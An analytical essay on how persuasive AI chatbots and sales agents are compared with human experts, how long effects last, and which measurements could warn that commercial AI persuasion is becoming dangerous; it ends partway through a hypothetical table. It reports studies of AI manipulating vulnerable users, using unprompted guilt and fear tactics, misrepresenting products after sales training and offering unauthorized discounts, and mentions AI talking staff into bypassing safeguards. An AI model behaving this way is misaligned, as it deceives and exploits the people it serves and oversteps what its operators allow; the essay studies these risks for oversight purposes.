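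The human experts were debaters who had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first experiment, AI still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did. The debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

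Professional canvassers did no better. The researchers recruited 19 from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and gave them the issues a week ahead. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI beat them by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a cause they knew well, Save the Children, for which their firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that had also worked with petitions. Its relative advantage was larger than on the policy questions, so AI's lead over experts extends beyond changing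 what people say they believe.

Hackenburg's team also estimated how persuasive each human had been in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average. Some debaters were counted twice because they took part both before and after coaching. The humans within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a debater without coaching would have had to be more than eight standard deviations better than the average debater to match the AI.

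This doesn't rule out a rare, exceptionally persuasive person, because the debaters had only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to measure any one of them precisely. The researchers also didn't test successful politicians, experienced salespeople, or persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted. But if human experts had been close to a general limit on persuasion, an AI with ordinary instructions should not have beaten so many of them so easily.

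### How the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI limited to about the debaters' message length and speed. This restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters.

The restriction cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. When the number of claims was adjusted for, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more points than a person has time to type.

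Typing therefore handicapped the human debaters, who produced about 34 words a minute while composing their replies, whereas people speak at roughly 150. The software also stopped them from pasting in text or starting a reply early. A spoken contest might be much closer, and the experiments do not show who would win it. The AI's speed is still an advantage for a company that sells through a chat window, since its human sales staff would have to type too.

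Mercier's theory predicts that people will be wary of an anonymous stranger who makes many claims, but the participants in these experiments were not very discerning. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Vigilance may work better when people can check claims with someone they trust, or when a mistake would have consequences for them. People taking a paid survey have little reason to be careful, but people chatting casually with an assistant may not have much more.

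### How far a single conversation could go

An advantage based on volume must eventually run out, because people can read only so fast. Six messages of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The experiments suggest that each tripling in the number of claims adds a similar amount of persuasion. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, so another tripling might add 4 more. If the text also tripled in length, it would take 22 minutes to read, and many people would give up or skim.

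AI could still become more persuasive in other ways, for instance by choosing better arguments or earning more trust. GPT-5 was more persuasive when nobody told it to concentrate on facts, so there is more than one way to persuade people. But AI doesn't seem to have improved nearly as fast at persuasion as at mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from 1 to 41 percent between June 2024 and December 2025. In the British experiments, telling models to use information produced an average effect of 10.6 points with the models of early 2025 and 13.9 with those of the expert contest. The issues differed, so even that modest rise is uncertain. The rise is consistent with a ceiling not far above today's models, but also with slow growth that continues for years.

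Overriding persuasion would produce much larger shifts than any of these results. If the average person starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, moving everyone to complete agreement would take an average shift of 50 points. The AI's 13.9-point shift is a little over a quarter of that.

### Opponents who changed sides

Averages can hide large changes in some people. Of the participants in Hackenburg's experiments who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48 percent ended up supporting it. This is evidence against the idea that people who disagree will refuse to listen. The *Science* study estimated that its most persuasive combination would move initial opponents by 26.1 points, well above the average for all participants. Opponents have more room to move, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 in agreement can rise by only 10 points.

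The 48 percent figure may overstate how far people were persuaded. A person who starts at 45 needs only a small shift to move from opposition to support, and some people change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Chen and colleagues' second experiment provides a firmer figure because it had a comparison group. When the chatbots argued for a $15 minimum wage or for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, they raised support among opponents by 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. When they argued against the same policies, their effects on supporters were smaller, from 8 to 12 points. The researchers can't tell whether the models argued better for one side or the people on the other side were easier to persuade.

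The experiments show that many people who disagree with a contested policy can change their minds within minutes, but they do not show this for people whose position is part of their identity. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points, and few people changed how they planned to vote. A participant who opposes a policy has taken a side on one question and may not have thought about it much. Researchers could separate committed opponents from casual ones by asking people beforehand how much an issue matters to them and what they have done about it. They could then compare how often people who had marched or donated switched sides with how often people who had only stated an opinion did.

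### Ten months later

Most of the AI's influence on the policy questions disappeared within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among these participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

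The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. However, people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained after several checks for bias from dropouts. The remaining effect also makes it unlikely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Opinions seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the AI's 12.9 points had kept shrinking to 42 percent of their size every month, almost nothing would have been left after ten:

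12.9 × 0.42¹⁰ ≈ 0.002 points

The actual figure of 1.9 suggests that a small part of the change becomes a fairly stable opinion. The two studies used different models and issues, so the shape of the curve is only a guess. Still, measuring AI persuasion immediately after a conversation, as most experiments do, greatly overstates how much of it lasts.

The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, with 14 percent of it remaining, compared with 5 percent of theirs. Under Petty and Cacioppo's model, we would expect the AI's effect to fade especially fast, because people who face many claims in quick succession have little time to think about each one. Either participants thought about the AI's arguments more than we would expect from its speed, or a few of its many claims had a lasting effect.

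The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this decision. The estimated difference between them fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, and the true difference could easily be zero. The charity kept the first donations but would have had to persuade people again to get a second.

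### Attention and repetition

In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts the British finding that chatbots can persuade people with dense, compelling arguments. He still expects little effect on elections in the near future, because the researchers paid people to take part and deeply held beliefs are hard to move. He also thinks people will learn to discount what AI tells them, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust.

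Payment explains only part of people's willingness to talk. In the *Science* study, participants could collect their fee after two turns, yet conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Many people seem happy to continue a political discussion with an AI once they have begun. Getting them to begin is harder, and very few people responded to Chen and colleagues' earlier paid invitations on Meta. Making the AI more persuasive does not solve this problem, because its arguments can't affect people who never read them.

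Repeated conversations could weaken the limits on both attention and lasting change, especially with an assistant that people already consult every day. Suppose each conversation left a permanent shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added up. Seven conversations would leave a lasting change of about 13 points, as large as the immediate effect of one. The total might be much smaller, since later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments, and people might tire of the subject or hear the other side in between. It could also be larger if people came to trust the assistant. Mercier's example of gay marriage suggests that years of conversation with trusted people can change opinions that no advertising campaign could. The eight-week experiment with a quietly persuasive chatbot found only a tiny shift, but many of its users never discussed the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues list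 repeated conversation among the main questions for future research. An experiment that followed the same people through a year of regular, openly persuasive conversations would test the ceiling on influence much better than another study of a single conversation.

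## If commercial systems became dangerously persuasive, would their results show it?

Advertisers have spent trillions of dollars over several decades trying to get people to buy things, and most people who see an ad still don't buy. Some people conclude that overwhelming persuasion is probably impossible, or at least a long way off. This argument assumes that commercial results would have revealed that ability if anyone had it.

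### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Advertisers have wanted to control what people buy, and have had the money and data to try.
2. If those resources were enough to achieve control, somebody would have discovered how.
3. Whoever discovered it would have used it, and other people would have noticed.
4. Nobody has noticed anything of the kind.

Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular myths, argues that advertisers can't be hypnotizing anyone into buying, because clearance aisles are full of things that too few people wanted. In online debates about AI, people similarly argue that ads are often badly targeted, even though a platform that could target them perfectly would make a fortune.

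*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a forum essay, also describes two famous cases of supposed manipulation that did not happen as claimed. A 1957 study reporting that subliminal Coca-Cola ads raised sales was fabricated. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for claiming to target voters by personality, admitted that it had not used this method for Donald Trump's campaign. The essay concludes that "hyper-persuasion" is unlikely to be a serious threat at present.

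The essay also reviews ordinary sales techniques, such as making a small request before a large one. The correlation between using this technique and getting agreement is about 0.16, which the essay calls small. But if half of all people agree overall, that correlation means a rise from 42 to 58 percent. An increase of that size can be worth a lot to a seller, even though it is far from mind control.

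In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human persuaders are already close to the limit, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because many experiments only ask people to state a belief or give a small bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. AI outperforming professional canvassers at raising donations therefore doesn't refute their prediction. The experiment with two virtual index funds comes closer to refuting it, because a chatbot was better than human advisers at getting people to choose the worse fund. But those participants may have misunderstood the funds rather than knowingly given something up.

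Advertisers have had the resources to search for better short messages. Fortune (2020) described Persado, a company that tested 16 versions of an ad to estimate how well thousands of others would do. For an electronics sale, it found that a message about exclusivity ("You're on our list") worked better than one about urgency ("Over before you know it"). Until recently, however, a good sales conversation needed a person for every customer. Advertisers have failed for decades to find dangerously persuasive slogans, but AI that can hold such a conversation has existed for only about three years, so the lack of success so far is much weaker evidence about what conversation could achieve.

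The stronger the persuasion, the more likely other people would be to notice it. Suppose an ad could make half of its viewers buy boots when only 2 percent would have bought them otherwise. An experiment with 20 people in each group would almost certainly reveal the effect. Advertisers would also be very likely to notice the extra sales, though some people suspect that platforms are hiding such a power or holding back to avoid frightening users away. No such effect has appeared, which is strong evidence that today's ads do not have overriding persuasive power.

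Commercial results are weak evidence about whether AI can persuade better than experts, because they have already failed to show it once. AI began beating champion debaters in experiments in the last quarter of 2025. For the same quarter, Meta credited its new ad-ranking models with a 3.5 percent increase in clicks on Facebook, which is an unremarkable gain.

### How commercial results could miss a real danger

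Competing ads can cancel each other out. Suppose two brands of boots split a market evenly, and each brand's advertising adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a shopper will choose it. If AI makes both brands' advertising three times as strong, each still sells half the boots.

| Push from each brand's ads | Each brand's share | One brand's share if only it stops advertising | Lift from its ads |
|---|---|---|---|
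| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 18% | 174% |

Sales figures would show no change, but a lift test would show a very large effect, because the test withholds one brand's ads while the rival's keep running. Competition would therefore hide growing persuasive power only from people who can't see the lift test results.

Almost everyone outside the companies lacks access to most of the evidence. Platforms publish few of their experimental results, and a business that discovers an unusually effective sales pitch has good reason to keep quiet about it. Withholding data can also be the responsible choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the contest between AI and human experts, does not let researchers share most of the transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that many contain personal data, and that somebody could use transcripts marked with their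 persuasive effects to train more persuasive models.

The format of an ad can also hide a model's ability to persuade. AI lost its lead over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, and a ChatGPT ad card allows far fewer words than that. The same model could therefore be more persuasive than any human expert in a long conversation but seem ordinary as a copywriter. Its ad results would be weak evidence of how persuasive it might be in conversation if a company turned it into a sales agent.

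Average conversion rates can also hide severe effects on a few people. In one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, a chatbot therapist learned to manipulate only the users whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended on it too much. Suppose a sales agent did the same with 10,000 customers, 200 of them vulnerable, and talked ten of the vulnerable ones into purchases they couldn't afford. If 200 of the 10,000 would have bought something anyway, the lift would be 5 percent, about the same as the median Facebook campaign's.

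Cancellations might not expose the harm either. The forum review cites a finding that only about 1 percent of customers cancel a purchase after receiving written notice of their right to do so. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, about one in seven people who had kept their book gave it up once they learned which books the chatbot had been promoting. Many customers may never cancel because nobody tells them how the seller influenced them.

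Conversion rates also leave out exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. If a shopping assistant's lift stayed at 5 percent while its audience grew tenfold, the assistant would influence ten times as many purchases.

### Where else the danger could appear

Dangerous persuasion might develop in systems that sell very little, such as companion apps. Their makers earn money by keeping people subscribed, and often tune the apps so that users stay longer and return more often. AI safety researchers who wrote about persuasion in 2021 thought that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than ads do. They thought persuasion had remained weak largely because personal attention was scarce, and a companion app has an unlimited supply of it. They also reported that the makers of Replika, an early companion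 app, used guilt and game-like rewards to keep people talking.

A subscription app could gradually change what its users believe while producing no sales data except renewals. A high renewal rate would show that people wanted to continue, but not whether the app had changed their politics or cut them off from their friends.

The evidence that attachment leads to persuasion is mixed. According to the forum review, people tend to like things more as they become familiar, but the effect usually peaks after 10 to 20 exposures. Flattery makes people like the flatterer but does not reliably make them comply. But much of this research used simple stimuli or workplace relationships, which are not much like months of private conversation with an attentive companion. Although the review is sceptical about persuasion in general, it recommends more research on the long-term influence of AI companions.

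Scammers might also use dangerously persuasive AI. They have always needed people to keep up conversations with their victims, and AI could do this for far more victims at once. A scammer has no reason to publish conversion rates or report thefts to an advertising platform. The evidence would appear first in complaints to banks and the police, though some victims would be too embarrassed to complain.

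A suitable instruction can also be enough to make a general-purpose model persuasive. The chatbots that steered readers towards sponsored books and the models that beat the debaters had no special sales training. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. If one of these campaigns or operations became alarmingly effective, advertisers' results might not change.

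### How commercial results could raise a false alarm

Recorded conversions can also soar when nobody has become more persuasive. Better targeting can do this, and so can discounts. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of boots at $150 each, and each pair costs it $75. A sales agent starts offering 20 percent off, and sales rise to 130 pairs. Conversions are up 30 percent and revenue is up 4 percent, but profit has fallen by 22 percent:

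100 × ($150 − $75) = $7,500

130 × ($120 − $75) = $5,850

If an agent offered customers unauthorized discounts, anyone who looked only at conversions would think it had become much better at selling. This can happen by accident. In the trial of Javo, the company paused an agent on two websites because of unauthorized discount offers. Auditors found three such offers in the GPT-5.2 agent's messages and none in Javo's.

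An easier checkout has a similar effect. If a shop stops requiring customers to create an account, more of the people who have already decided to buy will complete their purchase. An AI agent can make buying easier too. Both agents in the trial could search the catalogue, check availability and put an item in the basket, so part of Javo's advantage over having no agent may have come from convenience.

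*Selling in the Wild* also shows how to remove this ambiguity. Javo and the GPT-5.2 agent had the same tools and list of permitted offers, so neither convenience nor official discounts can explain why Javo sold more. Better product advice, as well as stronger persuasion, could still explain the difference.

Changing the attribution window, the period in which a platform credits an ad with later purchases, can suddenly increase reported conversions. Suppose people buy 100 pairs of boots within a week of clicking an ad and 40 more over the next three weeks. A platform that extends its window from 7 days to 28 will report 40 percent more conversions from the same purchases.

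Growth in chatbots' share of advertising is just as ambiguous. A boot shop might move half its ad budget from search ads to ChatGPT because clicks there are cheaper or because its customers have started asking ChatGPT for advice. ChatGPT would record more conversions and OpenAI would earn more, even if the shop sold no more boots.

Lift tests correct for a longer attribution window and can show whether moving the budget increased sales. Discounts and an easier checkout also cause extra sales, and the tests do not rule them out as the source of a lift. A high lift is therefore good evidence that something a company did changed people's behaviour, but not that its wording did.

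### What has happened first so far

If dangerous persuasion developed first in commerce, we would expect systems trained on sales to surpass human experts before general-purpose models did. The published results came in the opposite order. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that general-purpose models, instructed to persuade people by giving them information, had beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. In Tannenbaum's results for Javo, published in October, the sales-trained agent had only matched ordinary human staff.

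The winning models didn't need to be trained on sales, which counts against the commerce-first view. Their advantage seems to have come from abilities every leading developer is already working on, such as knowing many facts and writing quickly. If general progress makes models this persuasive, the industry's enormous sales data may matter less than the view's supporters assume.

Meguellati and colleagues had found by December 2025 that people preferred a language model's ads to those of human experts. AI had therefore already beaten experts at one commercial task, but the experiment measured which ads people liked, not what they bought.

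The order of these results doesn't settle the question. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is a different task from selling a sofa, and Javo outsold a frontier model in an otherwise identical setup. The transcripts suggest that Javo's sales habits helped. It asked about the customer's needs before making a recommendation in 82 percent of conversations, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.2 and 81 percent for human staff. It resolved an objection in 60 percent, compared with 39 and 57 percent respectively. Nobody randomized these habits, so they may not have caused the extra sales, but they are quite different from overwhelming someone with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople might have done better against AI than their debaters and canvassers did.

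The opponents were different too, since Javo faced ordinary chat staff instead of experts.

The order of publication also doesn't have to match the order in which systems acquired the skill. Academics can easily give a public model a persuasive prompt and pay people to talk to it, but a platform has little reason to publish a study of its best sales system. Javo is also a small project by the standards of a large platform. Its developers tuned a medium-sized open model on 32 chips for 2,240 chip-hours, or about 70 hours if all the chips ran at once. A company with far more data and computing power could probably build something better, and may already have done so.

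Supporters of the commerce-first view should not explain away every unfavourable result by appealing to a stronger system that nobody has seen, because then no evidence could count against their view. Based on the public evidence, general-purpose models are a better place than commercial systems to look for AI that persuades better than human experts. This conclusion is tentative until somebody tests a large platform's sales agent against skilled salespeople.

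### How reassuring is a quiet year?

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how much an absence of alarming results should reassure us. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that you start with a 20 percent belief that some commercial system is already dangerously persuasive. Platforms then publish a year of lift figures, and all of them are unremarkable. Because of the missed alarms described above, you think there was a 70 percent chance of seeing such figures even if the danger is real. If it isn't real, the chance was 95 percent, because discounts or a new checkout could still have caused a surprising jump. Your new belief should be:

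(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 16 percent

A year of reassuring evidence has lowered your belief by only about 4 percentage points. The size of that drop depends heavily on how often the figures would look ordinary even if the danger were real.

| Chance of unremarkable figures if the danger is real | Belief after one year, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 30% | 7% |
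| 5% | 1% |

The bottom row is more like an ad that makes half its viewers buy, which would be very hard to miss. The top row is more like a system that is somewhat better than human experts but mostly writes headlines. So the argument from absence can be convincing when applied to overriding persuasion but weak when applied to anything less powerful.

Five quiet years would lower the belief to about 5 percent if each year provided independent evidence. But if something hid a model's dangerous ability this year, such as short ad formats, it would probably hide it next year too. If it hid the ability every year, four more quiet years after the first would add no reassurance, and the belief would stay at about 16 percent.

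Under the same assumptions, remarkable figures would have a 30 percent chance of appearing in a year if the danger is real and a 5 percent chance if it isn't, so seeing them would raise the estimated probability of danger from 20 to 60 percent. If discounts and checkout changes were common enough to produce remarkable figures in 25 percent of years without the danger, seeing them would raise it only to 23 percent.

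## Which signs would show that commercial persuasion is becoming dangerous?

Sales figures are an unreliable warning sign because they can soar after a discount or stay flat while a company's AI becomes dangerously persuasive. Early warning requires measurements that harmless causes rarely affect. Researchers have proposed a few such measurements for persuasive AI in general, and Javo's developer set limits for one sales agent. The other signs below are inferences from the experiments on selling and political persuasion.

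### Measures that researchers have already proposed

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests several "tripwires", which are AI capabilities that should trigger safety measures developers agreed on in advance. One is a dramatic increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured as the number of people who change their views or take a particular action per dollar spent. To test for it, a persuasion expert would design the most effective AI campaign possible, and researchers would compare it with traditional methods on randomly assigned volunteers. Karnofsky considers it unclear whether AI will ever become extremely persuasive. But a system that clearly outperformed professionals would be a warning sign of dangerous persuasion, including the risk that an AI could talk a company's staff into bypassing its safeguards.

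Political chatbots have not clearly crossed this tripwire, because Chen and colleagues' estimates do not establish whether the chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary ads do.

Sales agents may have crossed it already, though not by becoming more persuasive. Suppose that 10,000 conversations with either Javo or a human seller produce 220 extra sales, the earlier estimate for Javo. At 6 cents and $3.40 per conversation, each extra sale costs:

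Javo: 10,000 × $0.06 ÷ 220 ≈ $2.73

Human seller: 10,000 × $3.40 ÷ 220 ≈ $155

Javo would be 57 times as cost-effective as a person without being any better at selling. Karnofsky would compare it with the best existing method, which might be an ad rather than a human seller, so the true advantage could be much smaller. With either comparison, a jump in cost-effectiveness is not evidence that AI can now persuade people who were previously hard to persuade.

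*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, set a "yellow line" at a 60 percent success rate in changing opinions, above which a model deserves caution. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded this threshold in an experiment with people. Nearly all the models exceeded it when they tried to persuade other language models, which were easier to persuade than humans. In the report's 2026 edition, six newer models had success rates of 82.2 to 98.8 percent in a test of reversing attitudes.

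A threshold that every model crosses can't show which model to worry about. The success rate also doesn't measure how far opinions move. Qwen3-Max succeeded more often than Doubao Seed 1.8 (95.5% versus 82.2%), but Doubao's average shift was larger (3.64 versus 3.25).

Akbulut and colleagues measured a model's success separately from its methods. They measured success by how often people switched sides and whether they committed money, and methods by how many replies contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. They did not set a level at which either measure should cause alarm, though Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States, so a reassuring result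 from American customers may not hold elsewhere.

### Eleven signs, from strongest to weakest

A sign is strong evidence of danger if harmless causes rarely produce it. The limit on returns and cancellations in the table comes from *Selling in the Wild*. The other thresholds are judgments, and a reasonable person could halve or double them.

| Strength | Sign | Alarming result | Possible innocent cause |
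|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Sales training improves performance on belief tests | Transfer of at least 25%, still present a month later | The test topics overlapped with the sales conversations |
| Strong | People make costly decisions they had resisted | At least 10 more people in 100 give up something worth a week's pay | The agent corrected a real misunderstanding |
| Moderate | AI outsells the best human sellers | At least 20% more sales to randomly assigned customers | The AI replies faster |
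| Moderate | Buyers back out once they learn how an agent steered them | More than a quarter do so | People dislike hidden promotion even of good products |
| Moderate | Gains are concentrated among vulnerable people | Three times the average lift, with more refunds | These customers had the most to learn |
| Moderate | Lift per exposure rises with the audience and offer fixed | Lift doubles within a year | The agent gives better product information |
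| Weak | Effects persist | Half the effect remains after six months | People liked what they bought |
| Weak | Manipulative tactics appear that nobody designed | Their rate doubles after sales training | Replies became longer |
| Weak | Returns, cancellations and regret increase | Returns or cancellations rise by more than 0.5 points | More buyers are new to the product |
| Weak | A chatbot's developer rewards its answers for sales | Sales count in training, or answers increasingly favour advertisers | Advertisers improved their products |
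| Weak | Labels and warnings stop protecting people | A trial able to detect a 5-point effect finds none | The sponsored product was a good choice |

A developer rewarding a chatbot for sales is a weak sign of danger, but it can still be worth watching. The rewards have to start before the chatbot can learn from them, so this sign could appear long before any customer is harmed.

### Changed beliefs and costly decisions

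Testing whether training a model to sell also makes it better at changing opinions would be more informative than any sales figure. Even a large rise in revenue can come from better targeting, lower prices or an easier checkout, none of which can change someone's opinion of a tax policy. The test would compare a model trained on conversations matched with their sales records to an otherwise identical model trained on the same conversations with the records shuffled. If the first model changes more opinions, learning what sells has probably made it better at persuasion in general. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

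Success at persuading resistant people is informative because it excludes people who were about to say yes. Doubling a purchase rate from 2 to 4 percent requires a shift of only about 0.7 in log-odds. If 5 percent of a group would agree to something without persuasion, getting half the group to agree requires a shift of about 2.9, roughly four times as large.

Subscription companies could measure this without setting up a risky experiment. Customers who try to cancel an expensive insurance policy or gym membership have already decided against the company. The company could randomly send some of them to an AI agent and let the others cancel at once. Nobody would get a discount, and a cancel button would stay on the screen so that customers wouldn't give up on cancelling just because the conversation was tedious. Three months later, the company would count how many people in each group were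 still customers and ask whether they were glad to be.

The closest results so far come from politics. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in a contest with human experts, AI persuaded 48 percent of the people who initially disagreed with it to change sides, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. But these people gave up nothing by changing sides. The petition experiments tested real but low-stakes actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination and dieting. Nobody has shown that AI can talk many people into an expensive decision they had firmly rejected.

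### Better selling and lasting effects

To find out whether AI outsells the best human sellers, a company first has to identify those sellers. A seller with 200 chats and a true success rate of 10 percent would average 20 sales, but could easily make 16 or 24 by chance, so the top sellers in one month will include many who were just lucky. The company should pick its best sellers by their results with one set of customers, then test them against the AI on another set. Hackenburg's team did something similar for political persuasion. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The AI still moved opinions 5.6 points further than they did.

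In the latest commercial comparison, which used simulated customers, Javo and sellers with at least five years' experience were nearly tied. Javo scored slightly higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its score, 6.87 to 7.15, includes the sellers' 6.88. There were only 12 of these sellers, and their pay included $8 for each deal they closed. Scores also depend heavily on which simulator plays the customer. The models' scores with two different simulators had a correlation of only 0.24. A test with real customers would be much better evidence.

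A company could check whether lift per exposure (extra sales for each person who encounters the agent) is rising by keeping an old version of the agent running and randomly sending some visitors to it every quarter. Christmas, a recession or a popular new boot would affect both versions, so a widening gap between them would have to come from changes to the agent. Those changes could still be better product advice, so this sign is not among the strongest.

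No published series of measurements shows a trend. Javo's 21.6 percent lead over GPT-5.2 among visitors who chatted is a single measurement, from versions that the developer froze in April 2026. *Selling in the Wild* estimates that a new site could expect Javo to raise its revenue per visitor by anywhere from 2.3 to 17.7 percent, so a jump at one shop may mean only that the agent suits its products.

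Persistence is a weak sign by itself because people may keep preferring a product that is good. Customers who still prefer a brand of boots six months after talking to an agent may find the boots comfortable. Researchers could instead ask customers about claims they can't check by wearing the boots, such as whether the rival brand treats its workers badly. For comparison, 14 percent of AI's effect on political opinions remained after about ten months. There is no equivalent figure for sales agents, since Javo's trial tracked refunds and cancellations for only 30 days after it ended. Persistence matters most when another sign is already present, because lasting manipulation does more damage than brief manipulation.

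### Harm to customers

Javo stayed within all the harm limits its developer had set. Customers returned 4.0 percent of orders, compared with 4.1 percent without an agent, and cancelled 11.9 percent of bookings, compared with 12.2. Complaints fell from 0.20 to 0.18 per 1,000 visitors.

The limit on returns is looser than it looks, because it applies to the average customer. Suppose that 100 people buy boots without an agent and 4.1 percent of them send the boots back. An agent raises the number of buyers to 108, and the return rate rises by half a point to 4.6 percent, the most the limit allows. If the original 100 buyers behave as before, the eight extra buyers account for all the additional returns:

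(108 × 0.046 − 100 × 0.041) ÷ 8 ≈ 11 percent

Customers the agent persuaded could therefore return their boots at more than twice the usual rate without setting off an alarm. Javo's figures show no sign of this. But many people keep things they regret buying, so a company should also ask customers a month later whether they would make the same choice again.

A stricter test is to tell buyers how the agent influenced them. A company could offer every buyer a free return and explain the agent's instructions to a random half of them. Few people should change their minds if the agent sold the boots by explaining that a higher boot supports a weak ankle, but many might if it hid the drawbacks of the sponsored pair. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds after a similar disclosure. No company that runs a sales agent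 seems to have published such a test with paying customers.

Gains among vulnerable people are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues found larger gains among newer, less active and lower-spending customers, which could reflect either exploitation or useful answers. Returns and ratings did not get worse overall, but regret in a small group might not show up in an average. Comparing refunds and regret within each group would be more informative.

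Privacy rules can make this sign hard to see. Javo did not ask about or infer a visitor's age, health or financial hardship. That protects customers from an agent that might look for weaknesses, but it also stops the company from checking whether its extra sales came mainly from people who were old, ill or in debt. Independent researchers could survey a sample of customers without sharing the answers with the seller.

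### Changes inside the system

A company's training records would be the best evidence that it rewards its chatbot for sales. Outsiders have to look for changes in the chatbot's answers instead, and they now have a partial baseline. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched GPT-5.4's and Gemini's answers to 383 shopping prompts for phrases urging a specific step, such as booking a demo.

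| What the prompt asked for | GPT-5.4 answers urging a step | Gemini answers urging a step |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | 0% | 0% |
| A price or comparison | 0.21% | 1.04% |
| Help with buying or booking | 9.52% | 14.29% |

An increase in the first two rows would be the most suspicious, since those prompts asked for advice. The last row is less precise because it covers only 42 prompts. The phrase list would also miss subtler influence, such as leaving out a drawback or recommending an advertiser's product more often.

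Tannenbaum also gave a small model five invented shopping problems, once telling it to act as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a next step in two answers as an assistant and in all five as a sales representative. In both roles, it clearly picked the right product in three cases. Five cases prove very little, but they illustrate why researchers should measure the quality of advice separately from the pressure to buy.

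More frequent manipulation is a reason to worry about how a system treats people, but it is poor evidence that the system has become more powerful. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a goal but did not tell it to manipulate anyone, 8.8 percent of its replies about public policy still contained one of the eight manipulative tactics. Explicit instructions to use the tactics raised this to 30.3 percent, but often did not make the model more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's views.

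Sales figures may not reveal an increase in deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, one method of training a small Qwen model on simulated shoppers' choices barely improved its sales, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, despite instructions to be truthful. That is a 57 percent increase, though misrepresentation remained rare. In Javo's trial, auditors found banned pressure tactics in 0.01 percent of messages. The rates from the two studies aren't comparable because they count different things, so a company should compare each model with its own earlier versions.

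A checklist covers only the tactics its writers thought of. Auditors could look for new ones by comparing conversations that ended in a sale with similar conversations that didn't, then testing any unfamiliar pattern on other customers.

Researchers do not yet know how well labels protect people from a persuasive chatbot. The e-book experiment was too small to tell. If 60 percent choose the sponsored product without a label, reliably detecting a 5-point fall takes:

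16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,540 people per group

Repeating a trial of that size each year could reveal whether labels were losing whatever effect they have. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but those labels don't tell a shopper who paid for the advice.

### A sales agent's alarming quarter

Suppose the boot shop has become a large chain and uses a fictional sales agent called Trailmate. The chain installs a new version in July, and a manager compares two quarters in October.

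| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
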